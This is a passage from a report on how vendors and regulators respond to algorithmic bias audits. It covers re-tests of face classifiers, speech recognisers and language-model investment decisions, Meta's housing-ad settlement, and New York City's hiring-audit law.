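| Classifier | Portraits | Mugshot-style photographs |
|---|---|---|
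| Amazon | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Microsoft | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Open-source | 19.6% | 17.2% |

Amazon's error rate on the portraits had fallen from 31.4 to 3.3 percent since August 2018. Amazon had publicly disputed the 2018 re-audit, so a vendor that rejects an audit may still improve its product. The improvement came after the re-audit named Amazon, which also fits the idea that naming companies leads them to improve. But Qiu and colleagues warn that the companies may effectively have used the portraits for training by then.

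The mugshot-style photographs offer a partial check on whether Amazon tuned its product to the portraits. They were slightly easier than the portraits for the open-source classifier and Microsoft, but Amazon made about twice as many errors on them. This is what one would expect from tuning, although the two sets differ in too many ways to be sure. An error rate of 7.1 percent on unfamiliar photographs would still be much better than 31.4 percent, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

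Microsoft's measured error rate for darker-skinned women rose from 1.5 percent in 2018 to 4.1 percent, but the difference may come entirely from how the testers counted errors. Qiu and colleagues counted unlabelled faces as errors on the mugshot-style photographs. If they did the same on the portraits, four wrong labels and seven missing ones would give 4.1 percent (11 of 271).

*Saving Face* (2020) compared Amazon and Microsoft with Clarifai, whose gender classifier had not been through a public audit. On a set of celebrity photographs, Clarifai had notably larger gaps between groups. Testing on new photographs makes it less likely that Amazon and Microsoft had merely learned the portraits. But nobody had measured Clarifai earlier, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with Amazon and Kairos.

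Google's image search is a clearer example of a narrow fix. The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO? Google image results can shift gender biases* (2015) describes a study of searches for 45 occupations. Women made up 11 percent of the top 100 images for "CEO", although 27 percent of American chief executives were women. When researchers at the university tested Google again several years later, the results for "CEO" matched the current statistics. But a search for "CEO United States" returned fewer women, according to the university's announcement. Chirag Shah, the senior author, said the team had wondered whether the bias had "only been fixed on the surface".

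In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah found that adding a country to a search for an occupation could also produce strongly biased results on Baidu, Naver and Yandex. Google may not have deliberately targeted the single query, because a general change to its search engine could have worked better for short queries. Either way, an auditor who repeated only the original search would have reported that Google had solved the problem. Re-auditors should therefore repeat the original inputs to measure the change, then vary them to see how far it extends.

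### Speech recognition from 2021 to 2025

The 2020 speech audit included a request for vendors to improve their service for Black speakers. A direct re-audit would send the same recordings to the same five vendors. In their October 2026 study, Metzger and colleagues ask more broadly whether newer speech recognisers have smaller accent gaps than older ones.

The researchers ran 16 systems on eight datasets drawn from four collections of recordings. In each dataset, they found the accent with the highest average word error rate (WER) and subtracted the WER for mainstream US English or standard southern British English from that accent's WER. They then calculated the rank correlation between the systems' release dates and these gaps. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before.

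The gap narrowed significantly in only two datasets. The correlation was −0.75 for a set of accents from the British Isles and −0.60 for L2-Arctic, which contains second-language speakers. In the British set, however, the gap widened again with the most recent releases. The newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, had a gap of 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period.

The other six results don't rule out a moderate improvement, because with only 16 systems, a correlation has to be at least about 0.5 in size to be statistically significant. Four of the eight datasets also come from one collection, so they are not independent tests.

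Metzger and colleagues also compared newer systems with earlier ones. When a newer system was worse, its word error rate (WER) increased more on average for the minority accent than for the standard accent in all eight datasets, and significantly so in six. In the most extreme case, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than a previously released version of OpenAI's Whisper for speakers with a Nkore accent (Nkore is a Ugandan language). Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, so this comparison doesn't show that a company made its own product worse. But a company that switched from Whisper to MMS without testing it could have served some of its customers far worse.

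The study provides little evidence of whether the 2020 audit led to improvements. Many of the 16 systems are open models that anyone can download, not commercial services. None are from Amazon, Apple or IBM. Google and Microsoft have one each, and Microsoft's is a research model. The speakers also have regional and second-language accents, whereas the 2020 audit tested Black American speakers. But the results show that customers can't assume newer systems have smaller gaps.

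### Google's dialect experiment

One of the five vendors did work on the problem. Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, cite the 2020 audit's finding that Google's error rate was about 1.6 times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. The researchers, who worked at Google, wanted to train a speech recogniser on more African American English but had few transcribed examples of the short requests people make in voice search. They found more in four steps:

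1. They trained a classifier to recognise African American English, using about 20 hours of interviews from the collection that the 2020 auditors had used for Black speakers, along with recordings from YouTube and elsewhere.
2. They ran the classifier on untranscribed voice searches from the southern United States and the 70 largest metropolitan areas. It selected about 8.4 million recordings, or 1.8 percent of the total.
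3. A larger speech recogniser transcribed these recordings.
4. They used the transcripts to train the smaller recogniser further.

The researchers measured the *relative disparity*, which is the difference between the two word error rates divided by the rate for mainstream American English. Before the extra training, it was (6.5 − 5.2) / 5.2, or 25 percent, on the southern test set.

| Test set | WER, mainstream English | WER, African American English | Relative disparity |
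|---|---|---|---|
| South, before | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| South, after | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| Large cities, before | 4.3% | 6.6% | 53.5% |
| Large cities, after | 4.4% | 6.4% | 45.4% |

Garg and colleagues report a 38.9 percent reduction in the disparity on the southern set (38.5 percent in their abstract). The percentage is high because the original gap was small. The gap in error rates fell from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points, and people speaking African American English saw about one fewer error in every 200 words.

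On the recordings from large cities, the gap fell by only 15.1 percent, or 0.3 points, and a third of that came from a slight increase in errors on mainstream English. The researchers also used their classifier to choose the test recordings. If the classifier tended to miss some varieties of African American English, the recogniser would have had less training on them, and the test would not have revealed the problem. Garg and colleagues recommend further tests on recordings that the classifier did not select.

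The experiment is still good evidence that a vendor can reduce a dialect gap without collecting thousands of hours of new transcripts. Garg and colleagues call their method a step towards fairer large-scale products but do not report that Google used the new model in one, so the experiment doesn't show that Google's customers received the improvement. If Google named any products that use this training, outsiders could test them, preferably with new speakers, because the developers had already used interviews from the same source as the 2020 audit.

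### Language models that change or disappear

An audit of a language model can be difficult to repeat after only a year, because the model may no longer exist. Facchini encountered this problem with an audit of investment decisions. In September 2025, four models read a pitch from an invented startup and decided whether to invest and how much. Each model received the same pitch with different founder names and universities.

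By September 2026, Google had shut down one of the models and Mistral had retired another. A third, from DeepSeek, was no longer available through the service that Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name. Facchini tested it again, along with newer models from the same four companies and one from Anthropic, and repeated the test five weeks later with five additional pitches. The whole project took 13 months and 248,400 calls to the companies' APIs.

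One preference persisted throughout, with every model investing more on average in founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than in founders from less prestigious universities in the same countries. Facchini does not call this unfair, since investors may have economic reasons to value such degrees. The preference was useful because it was large enough to track over time.

GPT-4.1's average premium for an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966 over the year, although the prompts were identical. The overall pattern of nine effects, including those for gender and origin, also changed more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005). But none of the nine changes was individually significant under the strictest test. Facchini also had no record from 2025 of which model had answered, so the evidence that the model served under the name GPT-4.1 changed is suggestive but not conclusive.

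A model's behaviour may change much faster than this. The premium from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose by about €34,000 from €36,709 within five weeks, under the same model name and settings. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so it isn't clear whether this was a lasting change or unusually large variation between runs. Auditors verifying a fix should therefore run the test several times before and after the update.

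The DeepSeek results show how a re-audit can mistake a shift in bias for an improvement.

| Advantage for founders from elite universities | Older DeepSeek model | Newer DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding | 7 points higher | 33 points higher |
| Average amount, among funded founders | €30,435 more | €9,403 more |
| Average amount, counting unfunded founders as zero | €31,421 more | €75,055 more |

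The newer model often refused to fund founders from less prestigious universities at all, and the total advantage for founders from prestigious ones more than doubled. An auditor who looked only at how much money funded founders received would instead conclude that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds. Re-auditors should repeat the original measure and also check whether the same people are now losing out at another stage of the decision.

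Model providers decide how long an audit can remain current. Facchini examined the policies of five model developers and one hosting service, which promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave only three months' notice for a model in the study, although their policies said six. OpenAI's policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI plans to shut down this version of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat the test through its API.

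A company may also keep accepting requests under a model's name after replacing the model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed the change on its website, but the model's answers don't mention it. An auditor who missed the announcement could report that Gemini 3.7 Flash had improved when they had tested its successor.

Facchini recommends that every API response identify the exact model that produced it, and that changes to a model trigger a new audit. A fixed schedule is less reliable. New York City, for example, lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year, which is longer than any notice period in the study. Facchini also suggests auditing several models of the same kind, since a preference they share will probably remain after any one of them is retired.

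When a provider announces that it will retire a model, auditors can test that model and its successor on the same day, which removes the effect of elapsed time. Facchini could do this only for OpenAI. GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities an average of €12,966 more, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave them €24,987 more. The difference between the two models was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, so a deployer that switched models could not have assumed either that the old audit still applied or that the bias had grown.

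## Withdrawals, settlements and audits required by law

A vendor may withdraw a system, restrict who can buy it or accept terms in a legal settlement, instead of improving the system. Auditors can't verify most of these responses by measuring error rates again.

### Face recognition and the police

By the spring of 2020, outside tests had found high error rates in face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and false matches in Amazon's face recognition. On 25 May a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and mass protests against racism in policing followed. Within three weeks all three companies had announced limits on selling face recognition.

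IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software, and it shut down its API. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a federal law regulated the technology.

The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause, because Gender Shades had been public for more than two years and Amazon had spent much of that time defending its sales to police. But the audits may help explain why the companies gave up this particular product. Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling the product to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited the audit in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco and other cities had also begun to restrict the technology.

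Each commitment is narrower than it first sounded:

- **Amazon** extended its pause in May 2021 until further notice. The pause covers police use of face recognition, not Rekognition's other features. In January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects included one in which the FBI planned to use Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images and video. Amazon said this did not break its promise, but outsiders can't see which features a customer uses.
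- **Microsoft** made its 2020 promise about police departments in the United States, not those in other countries. In 2024 it also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition.
- **IBM** won a British government contract in 2023, worth £54.7 million, for a biometrics system that would match faces for police and immigration officers. It said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment, because the system was neither general-purpose nor meant for mass surveillance.

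A sales limit also applies only to the company that sets it, so a police force that can't buy from Amazon can still buy from Clearview AI, for example. The three announcements therefore don't show that police now use face recognition less, or that it leads them to suspect fewer innocent people.

### Features that vendors removed

Twitter's removal of automatic cropping is easier to check, because anyone could post a tall photograph and see what happened. The company's own analysis had found that the cropping departed from equal treatment by 8 percent in favour of women and 4 percent in favour of white people. These effects were smaller than the examples users had shared might suggest. Twitter decided that people should choose how to crop their own pictures, rather than trying to retrain the model.

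In June 2022 Microsoft closed several face-analysis features to new customers, including its labels for emotion, gender and age. Existing customers lost access a year later, but Microsoft kept some of the features for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. A 2018 audit of the emotion labels by the researcher Lauren Rhue had found that Microsoft's software rated Black basketball players as more contemptuous than white players when their expressions were ambiguous.

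High error rates don't explain why Microsoft withdrew the gender label, since by 2021 its product was mislabelling only about 4 percent of the darker-skinned women in the Gender Shades portraits. The company said that experts did not agree on what emotions are or whether software could infer them from faces, and that customers could use such labels to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. The concern about misuse differs from the objection in Gender Shades, because even a perfectly accurate gender label can be misused. The withdrawal also ended outside testing of the product, so nobody can find out whether the improvement would have lasted.

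In the same announcement, Microsoft responded to the 2020 speech audit by Koenecke and colleagues. It said that its testing before release had not properly covered the diversity of speech, and that it had consulted a sociolinguist and was collecting more data. It did not give new error rates for Black speakers, so the announcement does not show whether the problem was fixed.

HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, said in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It continued to analyse what they said. The pressure to stop came from a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaigning group, and from critics who doubted that a face reveals how well someone will do a job. No outside team had measured error gaps in the product. HireVue said its own research had found that the facial data added little to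 its predictions.

HireVue made this announcement alongside the results of an audit it had commissioned, but the audit may not have led to the change. Alex Engler, a Brookings researcher who read the audit, wrote that it had not examined facial analysis at all. Applicants can't easily check the change, because they see a camera either way.

### Which outcomes outsiders have checked

The table leaves out improved models such as those in the 2018 re-audit of Gender Shades.

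| Company and change | What testing had found | Other pressure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM ends general-purpose face recognition, 2020 | High gender-label errors for darker-skinned women | Protests, local bans | Announced; anyone could see that the API had closed |
| Amazon pauses police use, 2020 | False matches; high gender-label errors for darker-skinned women | Protests, shareholders, local bans | Announced; customers' use is not public |
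| Microsoft stops sales to US police, 2020 | High gender-label errors for darker-skinned women in 2017, much lower in 2018 | Protests, local bans | Announced; sales are not public |
| Twitter removes automatic cropping, 2021 | Small gaps by race and gender | Users' complaints | Announced; any user could see the change |
| HireVue ends facial analysis, 2021 | No outside measurement | Legal complaint, doubts about the science | Announced; hard for applicants to check |
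| Microsoft retires emotion and gender labels, 2022 | Racial gaps in emotion labels; earlier gender-label errors | Doubts about the science, privacy | Announced; any customer could check |
| Meta changes delivery of housing ads, 2023 | Skewed audiences by race and gender | Government lawsuit | Verified, with side effects |
| Meta extends the change to job and credit ads | Skewed audiences by race and gender | None binding | Announced; an outside test found little effect |

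### Meta's settlement over housing advertisements

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithm then decides which of those people see it. From 2019, academic auditors ran pairs of ads with the same neutral targeting and found that the algorithm delivered them to audiences skewed by race and gender. Journalists and civil-rights groups had documented related problems.

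Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Meta changed the tools that advertisers used to find people similar to their existing customers. Outside researchers later tested the revised tools and found that demographic bias persisted.

In 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta for discrimination in housing ads and settled the case. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054 and had to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system works and tests it from outside the company.

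The settlement compares two shares for each group. The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of all the ads of any kind that Meta has shown to the eligible audience in the past 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is its share of the times Meta has shown this particular ad. The settlement calls the mismatch between them the variance, though it isn't the variance used in statistics:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

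Suppose the eligible ratio is 45 percent men and 55 percent women, but an ad's delivery is 30 percent men and 70 percent women. The variance is ½ × (15 + 15), or 15 percentage points, so 15 percent of the ad's showings would have to move from women to men to remove the mismatch.

While an ad is running, Meta's system measures the variance and adjusts the ad's bids to reach particular users. For 91.7 percent of housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, the variance by gender must be no more than 10 points. The equivalent target for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes, is 81 percent.

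The consulting firm Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance. The Justice Department consented to the choice, but Meta proposed the firm and pays it. Every four months, Guidehouse recalculates the variances from summary figures that Meta supplies and compares them with the targets. It does not run test ads and has no access to Meta's internal data, so it can do little to check whether the summary figures are right.

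### Testing the remedy from outside

Imana and colleagues ran the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, such as golf, hair products and university courses. They ran 36 pairs, each on two similar audiences of about 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, and spent $20 on each ad.

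In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance by race was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5. The variance by gender was already below 5 points in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

The size of this success is uncertain, because outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios. Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery of all the ads that ran with the system on, which makes those ads look close to the target almost automatically. But the estimate can't explain why the system changed the hair-product ad's audience so much, from 60–65 percent Black without the system to 43–44 percent with it.

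The researchers then labelled the same ad as a job ad or a credit ad. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to both categories but had no legal targets for them. Black people made up 55 to 60 percent of the audience, much closer to the result without the system.

This comparison is unusually direct evidence that the legal duty mattered, since the company, the ad and the stated technology were the same and only the housing category had binding targets. But it used a single ad with three audiences, and Meta might also have had technical reasons for the weaker effect outside housing, such as having built and tuned the system for housing first.

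With the system on, an ad also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12 percent more to reach each thousand people. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, both of the groups being compared saw less of it, so Meta had partly equalised access by reducing it. Imana and colleagues tried balancing the audience by dividing an ad's budget between groups instead, and report that this reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method.

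The settlement's measure counts how often Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it. If Meta showed a job ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, that would count as equal delivery to men and women. Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it is shown a thousand times or a million. In a sample of political ads, Meta could meet the target for race without correcting the largest 19 percent of ads, which made up 79 percent of all showings. Imana and colleagues don't accuse Meta of doing this, but they recommend that Guidehouse check for it, using the reports it receives.

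Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. After that date, the settlement no longer requires Meta to keep the system or the reports. Anyone who can buy ads can still repeat the experiment without special access.

### New York City's audit law

Legal settlements usually follow years of complaints about one company, but a law can require an audit from every company that uses a certain kind of system. New York City did this for hiring with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

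The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer can publish an audit that shows severe bias and keep using the tool. Supporters of the law expected publicity to reduce bias, because candidates would avoid biased employers and employers would demand better products.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings, as a determined applicant might.

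| Employers | Checked | Audit reports found | Notices to candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets the score overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same product while only one needs an audit. The study calls this situation *null compliance*, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

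Researchers contacted employers to check the study's results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent retailers or warehouses, which hire far more people. But it's hard to believe that only 5 percent of the large employers in the sample used software the law was meant to cover.

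Later counts were also low. By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 44 reports published by November 2024, covering 116 separate audits. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had reports among them. For 25 reports from 2023, they found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024, although employers still using the tools needed a new audit each year.

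Some employers dropped their tools instead. One told the *Null Compliance* team that it no longer used them for jobs in New York City. Any bias in the software no longer affects applicants for those jobs, but they are better off only if the people who replaced it are fairer, and the law doesn't require an audit of those people's decisions.

### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

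The clearest evidence came when state auditors repeated the city's review of 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A complaint-based system is most likely to miss these employers, because applicants who don't know a tool exists can't complain about it.

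According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* reported that the department had more money and staff and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, favoured aggressive enforcement. That concerns the department's work in general and isn't evidence of a penalty under Local Law 144.

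### What a Local Law 144 audit can miss

The law requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by race, by gender and by the two combined. It doesn't require them to look at age or disability. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Missing data about applicants can make the published ratios almost meaningless. In 83 percent of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or gender of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* passed, and *x* further applicants are unidentified, its true pass rate must lie within this range:

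*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ pass rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Suppose 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black pass, and the pass rate for white applicants is 50 percent. The published impact ratio is 0.90. Suppose there are also 50 applicants of unknown race. If all 50 were Black and had failed, the pass rate for Black applicants would be 30 percent (45 / 150) and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were Black and had passed, the ratio would be 1.27.

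Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the published ratios could fall below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, because the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

The audits may also cover other employers' applicants, because employers that use the same tool can pool their data. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools shared many identical results, probably because they were based on the same analysis. Pooling can also hide disparities in individual jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found in pymetrics' records.

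If an employer has too little real data, the auditor can use "test data" instead. Gerchick and colleagues found two audits that could not show anything about how the tool treats people. In one, the applicant scores came from a random number generator, and in the other, the test data produced identical pass rates for every group.

For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio, which is one group's share divided by the other's, is 1.0, a perfect result. If the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144* that this measure could not reliably detect bias, because it ignores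 differences elsewhere in the distribution. They worked for Holistic AI, which became one of the main sellers of these audits, so their criticism applied to the simplest version of their own company's product.

Some companies nevertheless presented the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the published version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

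### Audits that employers keep to themselves

*Null Compliance* collected 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. These published results may understate how often hiring tools are biased. In interviews for a companion study, people who perform these audits said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. Another employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later removed it.

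An employer with a bad audit result may risk less money by breaking the audit law than by following it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if each day counts as one violation. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help applicants or the federal government bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

Gerchick and colleagues report a less favourable result, with 53 percent of audits having at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures measure different things, since an audit with 20 ratios counts even if only one of them is low. The later study also covered an extra year. Some employers evidently publish unfavourable results, so the published reports still have some value, but the missing ones make the average unreliable.

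### European audit duties

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI for recruitment as high-risk, so providers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027.

Even then, the Act won't require an outside audit of most hiring tools, because it lets providers assess their own compliance. This contradicts Verma and colleagues, who write that officially designated notified bodies will evaluate high-risk systems, including those for employment. The Act also doesn't require providers to publish pass rates for each group, so an applicant in Paris could know less than one in New York whose employer complies with Local Law 144.

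The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed managers and watched staff carry out procedures.

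That approach can confirm that a company has a policy against targeting ads at children, but not whether children see targeted ads. Auditors also interpreted the same legal requirement differently and tested it in varying depth, so readers can't easily compare platforms. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated accounts, a method their own institute uses. These tests would help show what users see, but simulated accounts have weaknesses too, and inspecting documents remains a better way to find out who in a company is responsible for a decision.

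### When somebody has to act on an audit

An audit can directly affect a trial, without any press coverage or fine, because a judge must decide whether to admit the output of forensic software. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, in which judges excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory's own validation had covered.

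The same arrangement can give a weak audit too much influence. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with published standards in favour of admitting its results. But Jin and colleagues found that a laboratory can comply with such a standard without limiting the software's use in conditions where tests exposed failures.

A legal duty therefore seems to work better than publicity only under certain conditions. The Meta settlement set numerical targets for one company, and outsiders could test the result by buying ads. Local Law 144 covers far more companies, but lets each one decide whether it is covered and requires no particular result. Publicity may have prompted large improvements in the face-analysis products named in Gender Shades, but it depends on a journalist or campaigner taking an interest, and few would cover a vendor of warehouse hiring tests.

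### Audits nobody hears about

The well-known cases can't be used to calculate a success rate for audits, since many are well known because the company responded. Suppose researchers conduct 100 audits and 10 lead to a fix. If journalists and later studies mention 8 of the 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, a reader will find 17 cases and see a success rate of 47 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

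Those figures are invented, but each step has a plausible cause. A company that changes its product issues an announcement, which gives reporters a story and researchers a reason to test again. If nothing changes, no event prompts a report. The original team has usually moved on to other work, and a paper showing that an old problem still exists may be harder to publish than one reporting a new problem. The same selection affects hostile reactions, since a lawsuit or a suspended account gets far more attention than an unanswered email.

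Some fixes go unnoticed, so some audits that seem to have failed did lead to fixes. A vendor may repair a product quietly to avoid admitting fault, or long after anyone is watching. Outsiders learned that Amazon had improved its gender labels only because other researchers happened to test them later. Unnoticed fixes probably don't cancel out the bias towards publicised ones, but nobody has the data to say how much they reduce it.

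Researchers could get a better estimate by starting from a list of audits instead of a list of outcomes. They would record every audit when its authors notify the vendor, then test each product again after a fixed period, regardless of the vendor's response. Gerchick and colleagues recommend something similar for audits required by law. Employers would send each report to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place, and old reports would stay online. Some employers now replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers can't tell whether the results have improved.
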